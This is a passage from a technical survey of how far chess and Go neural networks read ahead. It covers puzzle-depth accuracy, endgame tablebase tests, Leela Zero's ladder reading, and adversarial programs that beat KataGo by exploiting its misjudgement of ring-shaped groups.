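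where *R* stands for the two ratings. Someone whose rating equals the puzzle's should solve it half the time, and someone rated 200 points lower should solve it about 24% of the time. Glicko-2 also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is. New puzzles have volatile ratings, so Razlighi and colleagues tested only on puzzles with at least 200 attempts and a fairly certain rating.

None of this depends on how a computer would solve the puzzle, but the ratings still predict the failures of networks well. BT4 solves 93.9% of the 100,000 puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues sampled from the whole database, but only 60.0% of their puzzles rated 2400 or higher. That is still a strong result, since a person rated 2400 would be expected to solve at most half of the puzzles at or above that rating. Among the 100,000 puzzles, those BT4 solves have a mean rating of 1429, and those it fails have a mean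 of 2190. The image model solves 89.8% of whole puzzles rated below 1000 and 3.8% of those rated above 2500. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) finds that language models' solve rates also correlate significantly with the ratings, though it points out that nobody has calibrated the ratings for these models.

Developers have long used puzzle rating bands to compare networks. In 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* described a test on 1,000 puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800, in which a network had to find every move of the solution. BT4, playing from one of its policy heads, beat the published score of Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network, even though that network had evaluated every legal move. Playing from the value head instead of the policy head typically added about 150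 rating points. Some solutions needed as many as eight solver moves and others far fewer, but the comparison sorted puzzles only by rating.

None of these results establish whether the networks fail because the line is long or for some other reason. BT4's accuracy is 60.0% on highly rated puzzles, close to its 58.0% on mates in exactly five. A long line tends to raise a puzzle's rating, so both figures could reflect the same weakness.

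### Accuracy by required search depth

Required search depth comes from Stockfish, so it doesn't depend on human solvers. The table gives the first-move accuracy that Razlighi and colleagues measured at each required depth for their two models, read out in one step, and for three baselines. Copying means playing the most common move among the 16 most similar training positions.

| Required depth | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 10–30 |
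|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 7,748 | 1,246 | 537 | 317 | 145 |
| Video model | 69.2% | 47.5% | 44.1% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Image model | 67.8% | 48.0% | 41.5% | 37.9% | 39.3% |
| Mate, capture or check rule | 42.3% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| Random move | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Copying | 29.2% | 19.4% | 20.3% | 18.9% | 15.9% |

The video model's accuracy falls 22 points between depth 1 and depths 2–3, then hardly changes, even when Stockfish needs a depth of 10 or more. This looks very different from BT4's results on forced mates, where accuracy clearly drops with every extra move.

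Razlighi and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't keep falling as the required depth grows from 2 to 30. The video model's results fit that conclusion, although the last group is so small that its true accuracy could be eight points higher or lower. The image model's results fit it less well, because the model scores 38.3% on all puzzles that need depth 6 or more, almost ten points below its score at depths 2–3. With this many puzzles, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

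The measure may also flatten the curve, because Stockfish can choose the right move at depth 1 even when the full line that justifies it is long.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The simple rule is also much less accurate once the required depth exceeds 1. It doesn't take the opponent's reply into account at any depth, so its accuracy can't be falling because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It falls because the obvious move is right less often in these puzzles, and some of the video model's drop may have the same cause.

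A standard correction for guessing gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the model really recognises the answer in a share *k* of the puzzles and guesses in the rest, and its guesses are right at a rate *g*. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which rearranges to

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

With the simple rule's accuracy as *g*, the video model's corrected scores from the shallowest group to the deepest are about 47%, 31%, 27%, 27% and 27%. The image model's are 44%, 32%, 23%, 23% and 20%. These scores are calculated from the table, and Razlighi and colleagues don't report them.

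The correction reduces the video model's first drop from 22 points to 15, so more obvious answers account for only part of the advantage at depth 1. Beyond depth 4, the video model's curve is flat, while the image model's still slopes down a little.

The calculation assumes that when a model doesn't recognise the answer, it guesses exactly as well as the rule does across the whole group. This is unlikely. The model probably recognises many of the answers that the rule would also find, which would leave harder puzzles to guess at and make the corrected scores too low. But a trained network may guess much better than a rule based only on mates, captures and checks, which would make them too high. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. With a random legal move as the guess, the video model's corrected scores are 67%, 45%, 41%, 38% and 42%, which again show one large drop followed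 by little change.

The same correction almost removes the drop in score on sacrifices. With the simple rule as the guess, the video model scores 42% on all puzzles and 39% on sacrifices.

### Comparing puzzles with the same rating

Razlighi and colleagues also compared deep and shallow puzzles within the same rating band. Across all ratings, the video model's accuracy is about 23 points lower on puzzles that need depth 6 or more than on the others. Within rating bands, this gap shrinks to 2.4 points, and the image model's gap shrinks from about 25 points to 8.3.

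People also find long lines hard to see, so depth is one of the things that raise a puzzle's rating. Depth may therefore matter more to the video model than this result seems to suggest, even though general difficulty appears to explain nearly everything. If people fail a deep puzzle and a shallow one equally often, so that both are rated 2200, the shallow one must be hard for some other reason, perhaps because its winning move is a quiet one that few players consider. A comparison of the two therefore measures difficulty from depth against difficulty from other sources.

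A gap close to zero shows that depth hurts the video model about as much as it hurts people, relative to other kinds of difficulty. Depth may still hurt both. The image model's larger gap suggests that depth hurts that model more than it hurts people.

### Composed problems, where deeper mates were easier

Length and difficulty are correlated in puzzles from real games because players overlook long lines, but they need not be in composed problems, where the composer designs the position. In 2024, a critic of the look-ahead paper by Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on such problems and found that it solved deeper mates more often than shorter ones.

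The critic began with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Many used invented rules or had solutions that Stockfish couldn't confirm, and removing them left 54,424. In many of the remaining problems, White was so far ahead that almost any sensible move would win, and the challenge was to win as fast as possible. Leela's training never rewarded speed, so the critic kept only the 1,895 positions with exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

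Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. The critic suggested that short problems are harder because their first moves tend to be more surprising. A mate in two leaves the composer few later moves in which to put anything clever.

The value head's predictions also suggest that Leela chose the right first move without having found the mate. In the mates that Leela solved, the predicted chance of winning was around 40%, whatever the length, compared with around 30% in those it failed. If the network had found the mate, the prediction should have been close to 100%. The prediction depended heavily on material. In solved problems where White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average predicted chance of winning fell to about zero, although White had a forced win in every one.

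Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for the network. It might have got many first moves right partly by luck, because a move can look natural even to a player who doesn't see why it wins. If so, the test mostly measured how natural the first moves looked, and a rising curve is weak evidence of how well Leela handles long lines.

Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem. They took 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions had at least three plies and discarded any in which a much weaker network found the first move. A correct answer from Leela was then better evidence that it had detected something that wasn't obvious. But this filter changes the mix of puzzles too. They noticed that many of the remaining solutions began with a sacrifice, and suspected that the weak network was especially bad at these.

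The critic considered the same filter but decided against it. If the filter had removed every problem a weak network could solve and Leela had then done badly, people could have objected that the test deliberately selected positions that are hard for such networks.

Both objections would be much weaker if the test had kept all the problems and reported the weaker network's accuracy at each length. That accuracy could serve as *g* in the correction above. If the weaker network also did better on deeper mates, more natural first moves would probably explain the rise. Without this baseline, the test shows that longer mates aren't always harder for Leela, but it doesn't explain why.

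### Endgames with known answers

Programs have solved every chess endgame with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the outcomes and exact distances to mate in databases called tablebases. Researchers can use these to test a network without relying on an engine's evaluation.

Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for an older Leela network on more than 20 million positions with three or four pieces. Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added 830,716 positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so the network didn't have to choose the fastest win. They left out positions where every legal move led to the same result.

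The table shows how often the network made a mistake on its own and with three amounts of tree search.

| Pieces on the board | Raw network | 400 search rounds | 800 rounds | 1,600 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.009% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| Five | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

Haque and colleagues then grouped the positions by what they call decision depth. For a win, this is the number of plies to mate. For a draw, it is the number of plies in the longest loss that a wrong move would allow.

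The raw network's mistakes depended less on this depth than on how many positions had that depth. It made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when the mate was close. With 400 rounds of search, the pattern changed. In the ending of queen against rook, for example, all the remaining mistakes were at high depths, and Haque found no link with the number of positions. This makes sense because a search can reach a nearby mate and score it exactly, even in an unfamiliar position. The raw network can't do that, so its accuracy may depend more on how often similar positions appeared in its training.

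Wins and draws are another way to look at rarity. The next table combines the raw network's error rates from the two works with the share of positions that are draws.

| Ending | Share of draws | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 3.5% | 0.15% | 2.01% |
| Queen and rook against queen | 18% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| Pawn against pawn | 33% | 0.44% | 0.45% |
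| Queen against queen | 58% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| Rook against rook | 70% | 0.02% | 0.004% |

Where draws are rare, the network misplays them far more often than wins. Where they are common, it plays them more accurately. (The table leaves out pawn against queen and pawn against rook, because the published rates for wins and draws are too low to match the number of mistakes that Haque and colleagues counted.)

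However, rarity in the tablebase may not be the cause. A tablebase contains each position once, while Leela's training games repeat some positions far more often than others. Haque and colleagues suggest that future work count the training positions at each depth. Rare outcomes may also be harder to preserve. If almost every position in an ending is won or lost, a player who needs a draw may have only one move that keeps it. A network could then make more mistakes on draws even if it had seen many drawn positions in training.

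The number of safe moves also affects what these tests show about long lines. The longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 plies, and Haque found that the raw network chose a winning move at the start. But White is in check there and has only four legal moves, two of which keep the win, so a random choice would succeed half the time. The network also had to get only the first of White's 66 moves right. An endgame test scored this way can show that a network rarely throws away a distant win, but not that it would find a forced line of the same length in which only one move works at each turn.

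### Connect Four and a maze

Connect Four is another game in which the correct moves are known. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Razlighi and colleagues tested their image model on 1,000 positions in which neither player could win immediately or was threatening to. In 936 of them, the side to move could force a win. A move counted as correct if it kept the forced win, even if another move would have won faster.

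| Moves the winner still needs | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model keeps the win | 81.5% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 72.5% |

Accuracy falls by only nine points from the shortest wins to the longest, and is highest for wins in four to seven moves. Many positions have several winning columns, so these scores should also be compared with a baseline. Razlighi and colleagues used a rule that wins at once if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate threat, and otherwise plays the most central column available. The model beat this rule by 14 to 21 points in every group.

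Those margins imply that the rule scored at least 63.9% on wins in four to seven moves and at most 58.5% on the longest wins. Its accuracy therefore fell by more than five points, although it never looks beyond the next move. Guessing could explain a good part of the model's 12-point fall between the same two groups, but probably not all of it. With the rule's score as *g*, the model's corrected score is at least 48% for wins in four to seven moves and at most 43% for the longest. Razlighi and colleagues don't say how many positions each group contains, so it's hard to judge how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

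In all the tests so far, positions with longer wins could differ from the others in many ways besides length. Razlighi and colleagues removed this problem in a maze experiment with their video model. Each map has two mirror-image corridors, one of which is blocked by a single wall one to twelve cells away. The model has to take its first step towards the open corridor. Each map has a twin with the wall on the other side, so a model that ignores the wall is right half the time.

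In this setting, distance alone greatly reduced accuracy. A model trained to draw only the first step was right 99.4% of the time when the wall was one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three. From five cells onwards it did no better than chance. Another model was trained on the same maps for the same number of training steps, but it learned to draw the next eight moves of the route. It was right at least 99% of the time up to eight cells and 91.6% at twelve.

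With eight times as much training, the network solved every test map, so the first model's failure at five cells wasn't a permanent limit. A maze has no opponent and only one feature that matters, so these distances don't translate into chess moves. But the experiment shows that length can cause accuracy to fall steeply even when nothing else about the problem gets harder, and that where the fall begins can depend on how the network was trained.

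## How far can Go networks read ladders and life-and-death problems?

The Go ladder, a zigzag chase in which each move is nearly forced, is the closest parallel to the maze experiment in an ordinary board game. A 60-ply ladder is no more complicated than a 10-ply one, so a person who understands short ladders can usually read long ones too.

The result of a ladder often depends on a single distant stone. Go players call a defender's stone a "ladder breaker" if it lies in the path of the chase and lets the group escape. The attacker needs to know the result before starting, because a failed ladder leaves a long string of weak attacking stones.

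### Information crosses the board faster than the ladder does

Many Go networks process the board with 3×3 convolutions. Each one recalculates the values at a point from that point and its eight neighbours, so information moves at most one point per convolution. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied this in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that copies the design of AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, so information can move two points per block. A stone in one corner can therefore affect what the network computes in the opposite corner only after nine blocks.

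Each side has to play twice to extend a ladder one point along the diagonal, so a ladder breaker eight points away is roughly 32 plies in the future. Information about the breaker can cross that distance in only four of the network's blocks. A network could therefore judge long ladders without working through the moves, if it learned which stones on the diagonal matter.

### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

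Nothing in Leela Zero's input mentions ladders. Du generated 50 pairs of boards to find out how it handles them. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder with the attacker to move, but only one had a breaker in the path. On the boards without a breaker, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, the probability was 3.4%. (Both are geometric means.)

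The network clearly responds to the breaker, but these figures don't show how often it ranked the ladder move first, so they don't measure its accuracy. They also cover only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone.

Du then looked for the part of the network responsible. Each block holds 256 values for every point on the board, and a channel is one of these values taken across the whole board. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some channels with their values from the matching board with a breaker. The effect of a replacement is

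$$\frac{\ell_{\text{replaced}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

where *ℓ* is the logarithm of the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the clear board as if it had a breaker.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which would lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. This replaces only about one in 2,000 of the values in the 40 blocks. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

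The judgement also forms early. In one of Du's examples, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and by then channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards, with more than 30 blocks remaining.

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders, however. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared, the policy output changed completely but the channel barely changed. The channel probably registers something like "the defender has a stone down this diagonal", while other parts of the network recognise the ladder. It also works in only one direction, and the other three seem to have similar channels because a convolutional network doesn't automatically treat a rotated board as the same position.

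Some channels appeared to play out the ladder, but Du found that they had no causal effect on the ladder move. Du concludes that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics for ladders and doesn't search internally. The early timing supports this, since five blocks leave little room to work through 30 plies one by one. A signal that travels down the diagonal could count as a crude simulation of the ladder, but it would skip the individual moves.

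### Where the ladder reading fails

Du used only two starting lengths, meaning how much of the ladder is already on the board, because Leela Zero judged ladders much worse when they started shorter or longer than that. The failure on longer starts doesn't show a limit on how far the network can look ahead, since a ladder that has already run a long way has fewer moves left to read. Du's explanation is that players almost never play ladders out in real games, so long ones are very rare in the training data. That doesn't explain why the network also did worse on shorter starts, and Du gives no accuracy for either the shorter or the longer ones.

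A much larger test suggests that a network's design affects how well it reads ladders. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players. One network had only convolutional blocks, while the other included three transformer blocks, in which every point can draw on every other point at once. The researchers then froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender escapes from a ladder.

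On 166,500 test ladders from human games, the convolutional network predicted correctly 59.2% of the time and the mixed network 80.0%. Half the ladders ended in escape and half in capture, so always giving the same confident answer would score about 50%. The scoring also counted unsure predictions as wrong, so the convolutional network may have been right much more often than 59.2% when it gave a clear answer.

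Ten convolutional blocks can carry information a distance of about 20 points, just enough to cross the board. Information about a stone on the far side arrives only in the last blocks, leaving few layers to process it. That could explain much of the gap, but Ju and colleagues didn't group the ladders by length, so we can't tell whether the convolutional network failed mainly on the long ones. Their test also measures only whether the network contains information about the ladder, which the policy head may not use.

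### Go programs learned ladders late

The first strong Go networks already had trouble with ladders. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes bots that judged the whole board well but sometimes failed to make two eyes. They also lost games to ladders, though rarely, and the paper attributes these losses to how seldom ladders appear in actual games.

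AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play instead, and it had the same problem in 2017. After 19 hours of training, its games showed the fundamentals of life and death. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero understood them only "much later in training".

Two years later, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that their reimplementation of AlphaZero learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. They tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, ladder play generally improved while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed fixed, got worse when they lowered the rate, and then recovered. The program still made mistakes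 with 1,600 rounds of tree search per move, and 6,400 rounds helped but didn't eliminate them. These tests didn't measure the network without search, which probably did worse.

Facebook AI (2019) suggested that its program ELF OpenGo learned ladders by brute force, with each extra length needing extra training. If so, accuracy should fall with length, and the drop should come at longer ladders as training continues. The published results aren't grouped by length, so this remains a guess. Leela Zero has separate channels for the four ladder directions, which fits the general idea because its training apparently had to produce much the same check four times.

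Tree search may also be a poor source of training data here because, as Facebook AI points out, small chances of error compound over a long sequence. If a random playout had a 95% chance of choosing the right move at each ply, it would follow a 30-ply ladder to the end only about 21% of the time. Real searches do better because they return to moves that have turned out well, but they first have to reach a position where the network can evaluate the result. If the search rarely gets that far, the policy head can't learn much about long ladders from it.

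### Why KataGo gets the answer in its input

KataGo uses a conventional program to work out ladders, so its network doesn't have to. The network receives the results as part of its input, including whether a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. According to Du, such hand-made inputs help KataGo learn faster and play better. The original AlphaGo also relied on a separate program for ladders.

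KataGo's good ladder play is therefore not evidence of how far its network can read, which is partly why Du chose to study Leela Zero. Leela Zero couldn't read ladders at all a few years before Du's study, so self-play can eventually teach a network to judge at least the simple ones.

KataGo's design also lets information cross the board in fewer layers. In the Go Magic interview, David Wu explains that the original AlphaZero network had no component that could take in the whole board at once. One of the first changes he tried in KataGo was to let a single layer combine information from every point, and the network became much stronger.

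### Life-and-death problems have no published length curve

No one appears to have published a raw Go network's accuracy on life-and-death problems grouped by solution length, so there is no known Go equivalent of the chess results on mates in one to five.

Success with ladders is weak evidence about the shape of such a curve. In a simple ladder, one check along the diagonal can replace dozens of plies of reading. Life-and-death problems rarely have such a general shortcut. Many turn into capturing races, in which each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first, and counting the empty points is often not enough to tell who wins. A commenter on Du's article describes a group with two liberties that takes three moves to capture, because the attacker first has to make a protective connection. Wu adds that races can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes and three or four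 groups at once. A network can learn rules that cover most of these combinations and still fail on a rare one, whatever its length.

The closest available figures come from *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language-model benchmark that sorts life-and-death problems into tiers by human rank, solution depth and the number of plausible wrong moves. The paper tested language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and ran KataGo for comparison with 200 visits (rounds of search) per problem. A problem counted as solved if the first move was correct.

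These results come from KataGo with search, but Bai and colleagues also recorded whether the leading move at the very start of the search was correct. No move has been searched at that point, so the leading move should be the one the policy head rates highest. This is an inference from how the search works, and Bai and colleagues don't present the figures as results for the network alone.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
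|---|---|---|---|
| Average solution depth | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| KataGo's earliest choice, four options | 97% | 62% | 48% |
| KataGo after 200 visits, four options | 97% | 75% | 58% |
| KataGo's earliest choice, any move | 53% | 44% | 36% |
| KataGo after 200 visits, any move | 49% | 46% | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.5, any move | 27.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |

If the inference is right, the policy head's accuracy with four options falls by about half from the easy tier to the hard one. Search doesn't change accuracy on the easy problems and raises it by 10 to 13 points on the others.

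The four-option test may understate KataGo's accuracy, because Bai and colleagues took some of the wrong options from KataGo's own candidate moves. But guessing could also raise its score, since a random choice would be right about a quarter of the time. Complete KataGo records exist for only 100 problems per tier, so many of these percentages could be off by up to ten points. The tiers also differ in how hard they are for humans, so the fall in accuracy can't all be due to length.

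KataGo solves nearly all of the easy problems when choosing among four options, but only about half when it can play anywhere. It can probably read them, but it is trained to win the whole game, and on a board with one small problem in a corner the best move may be somewhere else. Bai and colleagues found that Logos, a Go language model trained on KataGo games, often played elsewhere instead of solving the problem. If KataGo does the same, its flatter curve with a free choice of move is a poor measure of how well it reads life and death.

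Kimi-K2.5, a language model from early 2026, can write out one variation after another, but when it can choose any move, its accuracy falls by a factor of six across the tiers. An ordinary tree search with no neural network did even worse, solving 5% of the easy problems and 1% of the others after 200 rounds. KataGo's earliest choice was right far more often in every tier, though it probably required no search.

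A proper test of the raw network would need problems with proven answers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such problems, which exact solvers solved from a set of 106. The solvers work out which part of the board matters and ignore the opponent's moves outside it. Each proof covers every relevant defence, so it could supply both the correct moves and a well-defined length. But 83 problems would give only a very rough curve of accuracy against length, because splitting them into four groups of about 20 would leave each group's accuracy uncertain by around 20 percentage points.

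### Endgames with exact answers

Exact solvers have also made it possible to compare the raw network directly with a small search. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) did this with endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and a few small areas remain. White can win by half a point, but only with perfect play. The solver treats each area as a separate small game and then works out the best order of moves, even when the full solution takes more than 60 moves.

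The table shows how often a weak and a strong KataGo network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Weak, raw | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, raw | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
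| Reduced versions of one puzzle | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A search of 100 visits adds about 15 percentage points to the strong network's score on the original and modified puzzles, or only three or four more puzzles out of 22. The strong network without search beats the weak network with search in every row, so better training helped more here than a small search did.

Husna and Müller produced the positions in the third row by playing out nine of the modified puzzles perfectly, so most of them have fewer moves left than the puzzles they came from. The strong raw network scores 94.3% on these positions, compared with 61.8% on the modified puzzles. The shorter solutions may explain the higher score, but so may the number of winning moves. Many of these positions have four to ten, while the original and modified puzzles have only one or two, so a network that reads less accurately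 is still much more likely to pick a winning move. Husna and Müller don't group their results by solution length, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

More search didn't always help either. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search increased towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, a short search found a winning move, but a longer one switched to a losing move. In another, the only winning move was on the edge of the board, and almost all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move.

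Unlike missed mates, these failures come from the difficulty of comparing several small gains that differ by less than a point. The moves in an endgame puzzle are mostly not forced. Husna and Müller found that KataGo performed particularly poorly on long corridors, which are narrow strips of empty points that one player can gradually push into. The network hadn't learned the relative values of these moves correctly, and it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

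## Why does KataGo misread groups that form a ring?

KataGo also misjudges cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a closed ring around other stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained and studied a program that beats KataGo by exploiting this error, even though the program loses to human novices.

### How KataGo loses a ring

The attacking program first places a small group in an area where KataGo is likely to become strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. For most of this time, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, perhaps by capturing some of the outer stones or connecting to another of its groups, but it plays elsewhere until no move can save the ring.

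Wang and colleagues describe one such game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo's predicted chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started the inner group, a small square that looked dead. From move 74 it slowly surrounded the KataGo stones around that square. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

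In these games, KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% most of the way through and often collapses just one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the prediction can stay high for many moves after the loss has become unavoidable.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Like KataGo, the attacker has a policy head, a value head and a tree search. But it learned only from its own moves, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. When its search needed a reply from KataGo, it ran KataGo's network on the position and sampled a move from the policy head, without access to the network's weights.

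An untrained attacking network would lose every game against a strong KataGo, so Wang and colleagues began training it against an early version without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. They then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and trained a second attacker, which learned to exploit rings.

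The table shows how often the second attacker, with 600 visits per move, beat the strongest KataGo network of the time.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the attacker's true win rate against 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because KataGo with 4,096 visits already plays much better than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In one game that KataGo lost at this setting, it left a large ring of stones that the attacker could capture on the next move.

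The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. A person can also use its method without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

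### Counting the same liberty twice

In an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's creator, Wu, suggested that the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. KataGo's network is built mainly from 3×3 convolutions, so it could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, if the values at one stone record three liberties to its east and the stone has one liberty of its own, the next layer can record four liberties to the east at its western neighbour.

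In a small example of how this goes wrong, a group has four stones with one liberty each, and every stone has two running totals, one for each direction along the group. In each round, a stone's total from the left becomes its left neighbour's own liberty plus that neighbour's previous total from the left. Its total from the right is updated the same way, using its right neighbour. The stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberty plus the two totals.

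If the stones form a chain, the totals stop growing because the chain has ends. After three rounds every stone has the correct estimate of 4. The second stone's total, for example, is made up of one liberty of its own, one from its left and two from its right.

If the stones form a ring, both totals grow by one in every round. After *t* rounds, each stone's estimate is

$$1+2t$$

This gives 5 after two rounds and 21 after ten, although the group has only four liberties. The second round counts the opposite stone's liberty twice, once from each direction. In a ring of 20 such stones, the estimate first exceeds the true total in the tenth round. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks, so it has enough layers to overcount in this way.

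This arithmetic only illustrates Wu's hypothesis. Nobody has found a liberty counter of this kind inside KataGo.

A correct method would need to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore connected points. If the code doesn't record where it has been, it works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Keeping this record would use more of the neural network's capacity, and training provides little incentive to learn it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games.

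Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training data contains huge numbers of such rings. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause of the misreading was the combination of convolutions and scarce data, even if the details of the counting turned out to be different.

### Breaking the ring removes the error

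Wu compared positions in which KataGo's stones surround an enemy group. In position A, the surrounding stones form a closed ring. In positions B and C they don't, but the inner group still can't escape. KataGo has no trouble with positions like B and C, but it consistently misjudges positions like A, whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the inner group.

The post's author doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since those problems contain no large ring.

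Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons using the network without search. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point. Every group kept the same liberties and life-or-death status, and the best next moves stayed the same, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically.

They also looked for the part of the network that responds to this change. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels changed in later networks that had trained on ring positions. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. The results show where the network distinguishes rings from other groups, but not whether those channels count anything.

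Wang and colleagues note that a conventional program already supplies liberty counts as part of KataGo's input, to prevent it from missing immediate captures. This complicates Wu's explanation, because it makes adding up liberties within the network largely unnecessary. The running totals may instead measure something broader, such as how safe the group is, since liberties alone often don't decide a capturing race. Such a total could still count the same source of safety more than once.

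A common test for false eyes can also fail on rings. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill. In the 2026 Go Magic interview, Wu says the usual test treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that both look false by this test, but the group is alive. Relying on this test would make a living ring look dead, whereas double counting would make a dead ring look alive. A network could make both errors. Wu says in the interview that people are still not entirely sure why networks misjudge these groups.

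### Is convolution to blame?

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker's search predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Pelrine, playing by hand, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Wu tested the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on individual positions, and all three badly misjudged rings. All these programs use convolutions and learned from self-play, so either could be the common cause.

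Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, separated the two by training a 16-layer vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. It learned only from its own self-play games and, by their estimate, reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

The original attacker still beat the transformer in 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, in a game recorded on the researchers' page *Vision transformer*. The network misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

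So a network can develop the weakness without convolutions. But a transformer could learn to pass running totals from stone to stone, so the result doesn't rule out double counting. It is also consistent with the other half of Wu's explanation, because large rings would be rare in the transformer's self-play games too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a network that plays only against itself may never play an opponent that builds these positions on purpose.

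The network's design still seems to affect how often the attack works. On average, the attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the baseline network of Ju and colleagues. They report that adding transformer blocks reduced this rate significantly, but the mixed network remained vulnerable.

### Training against the attack

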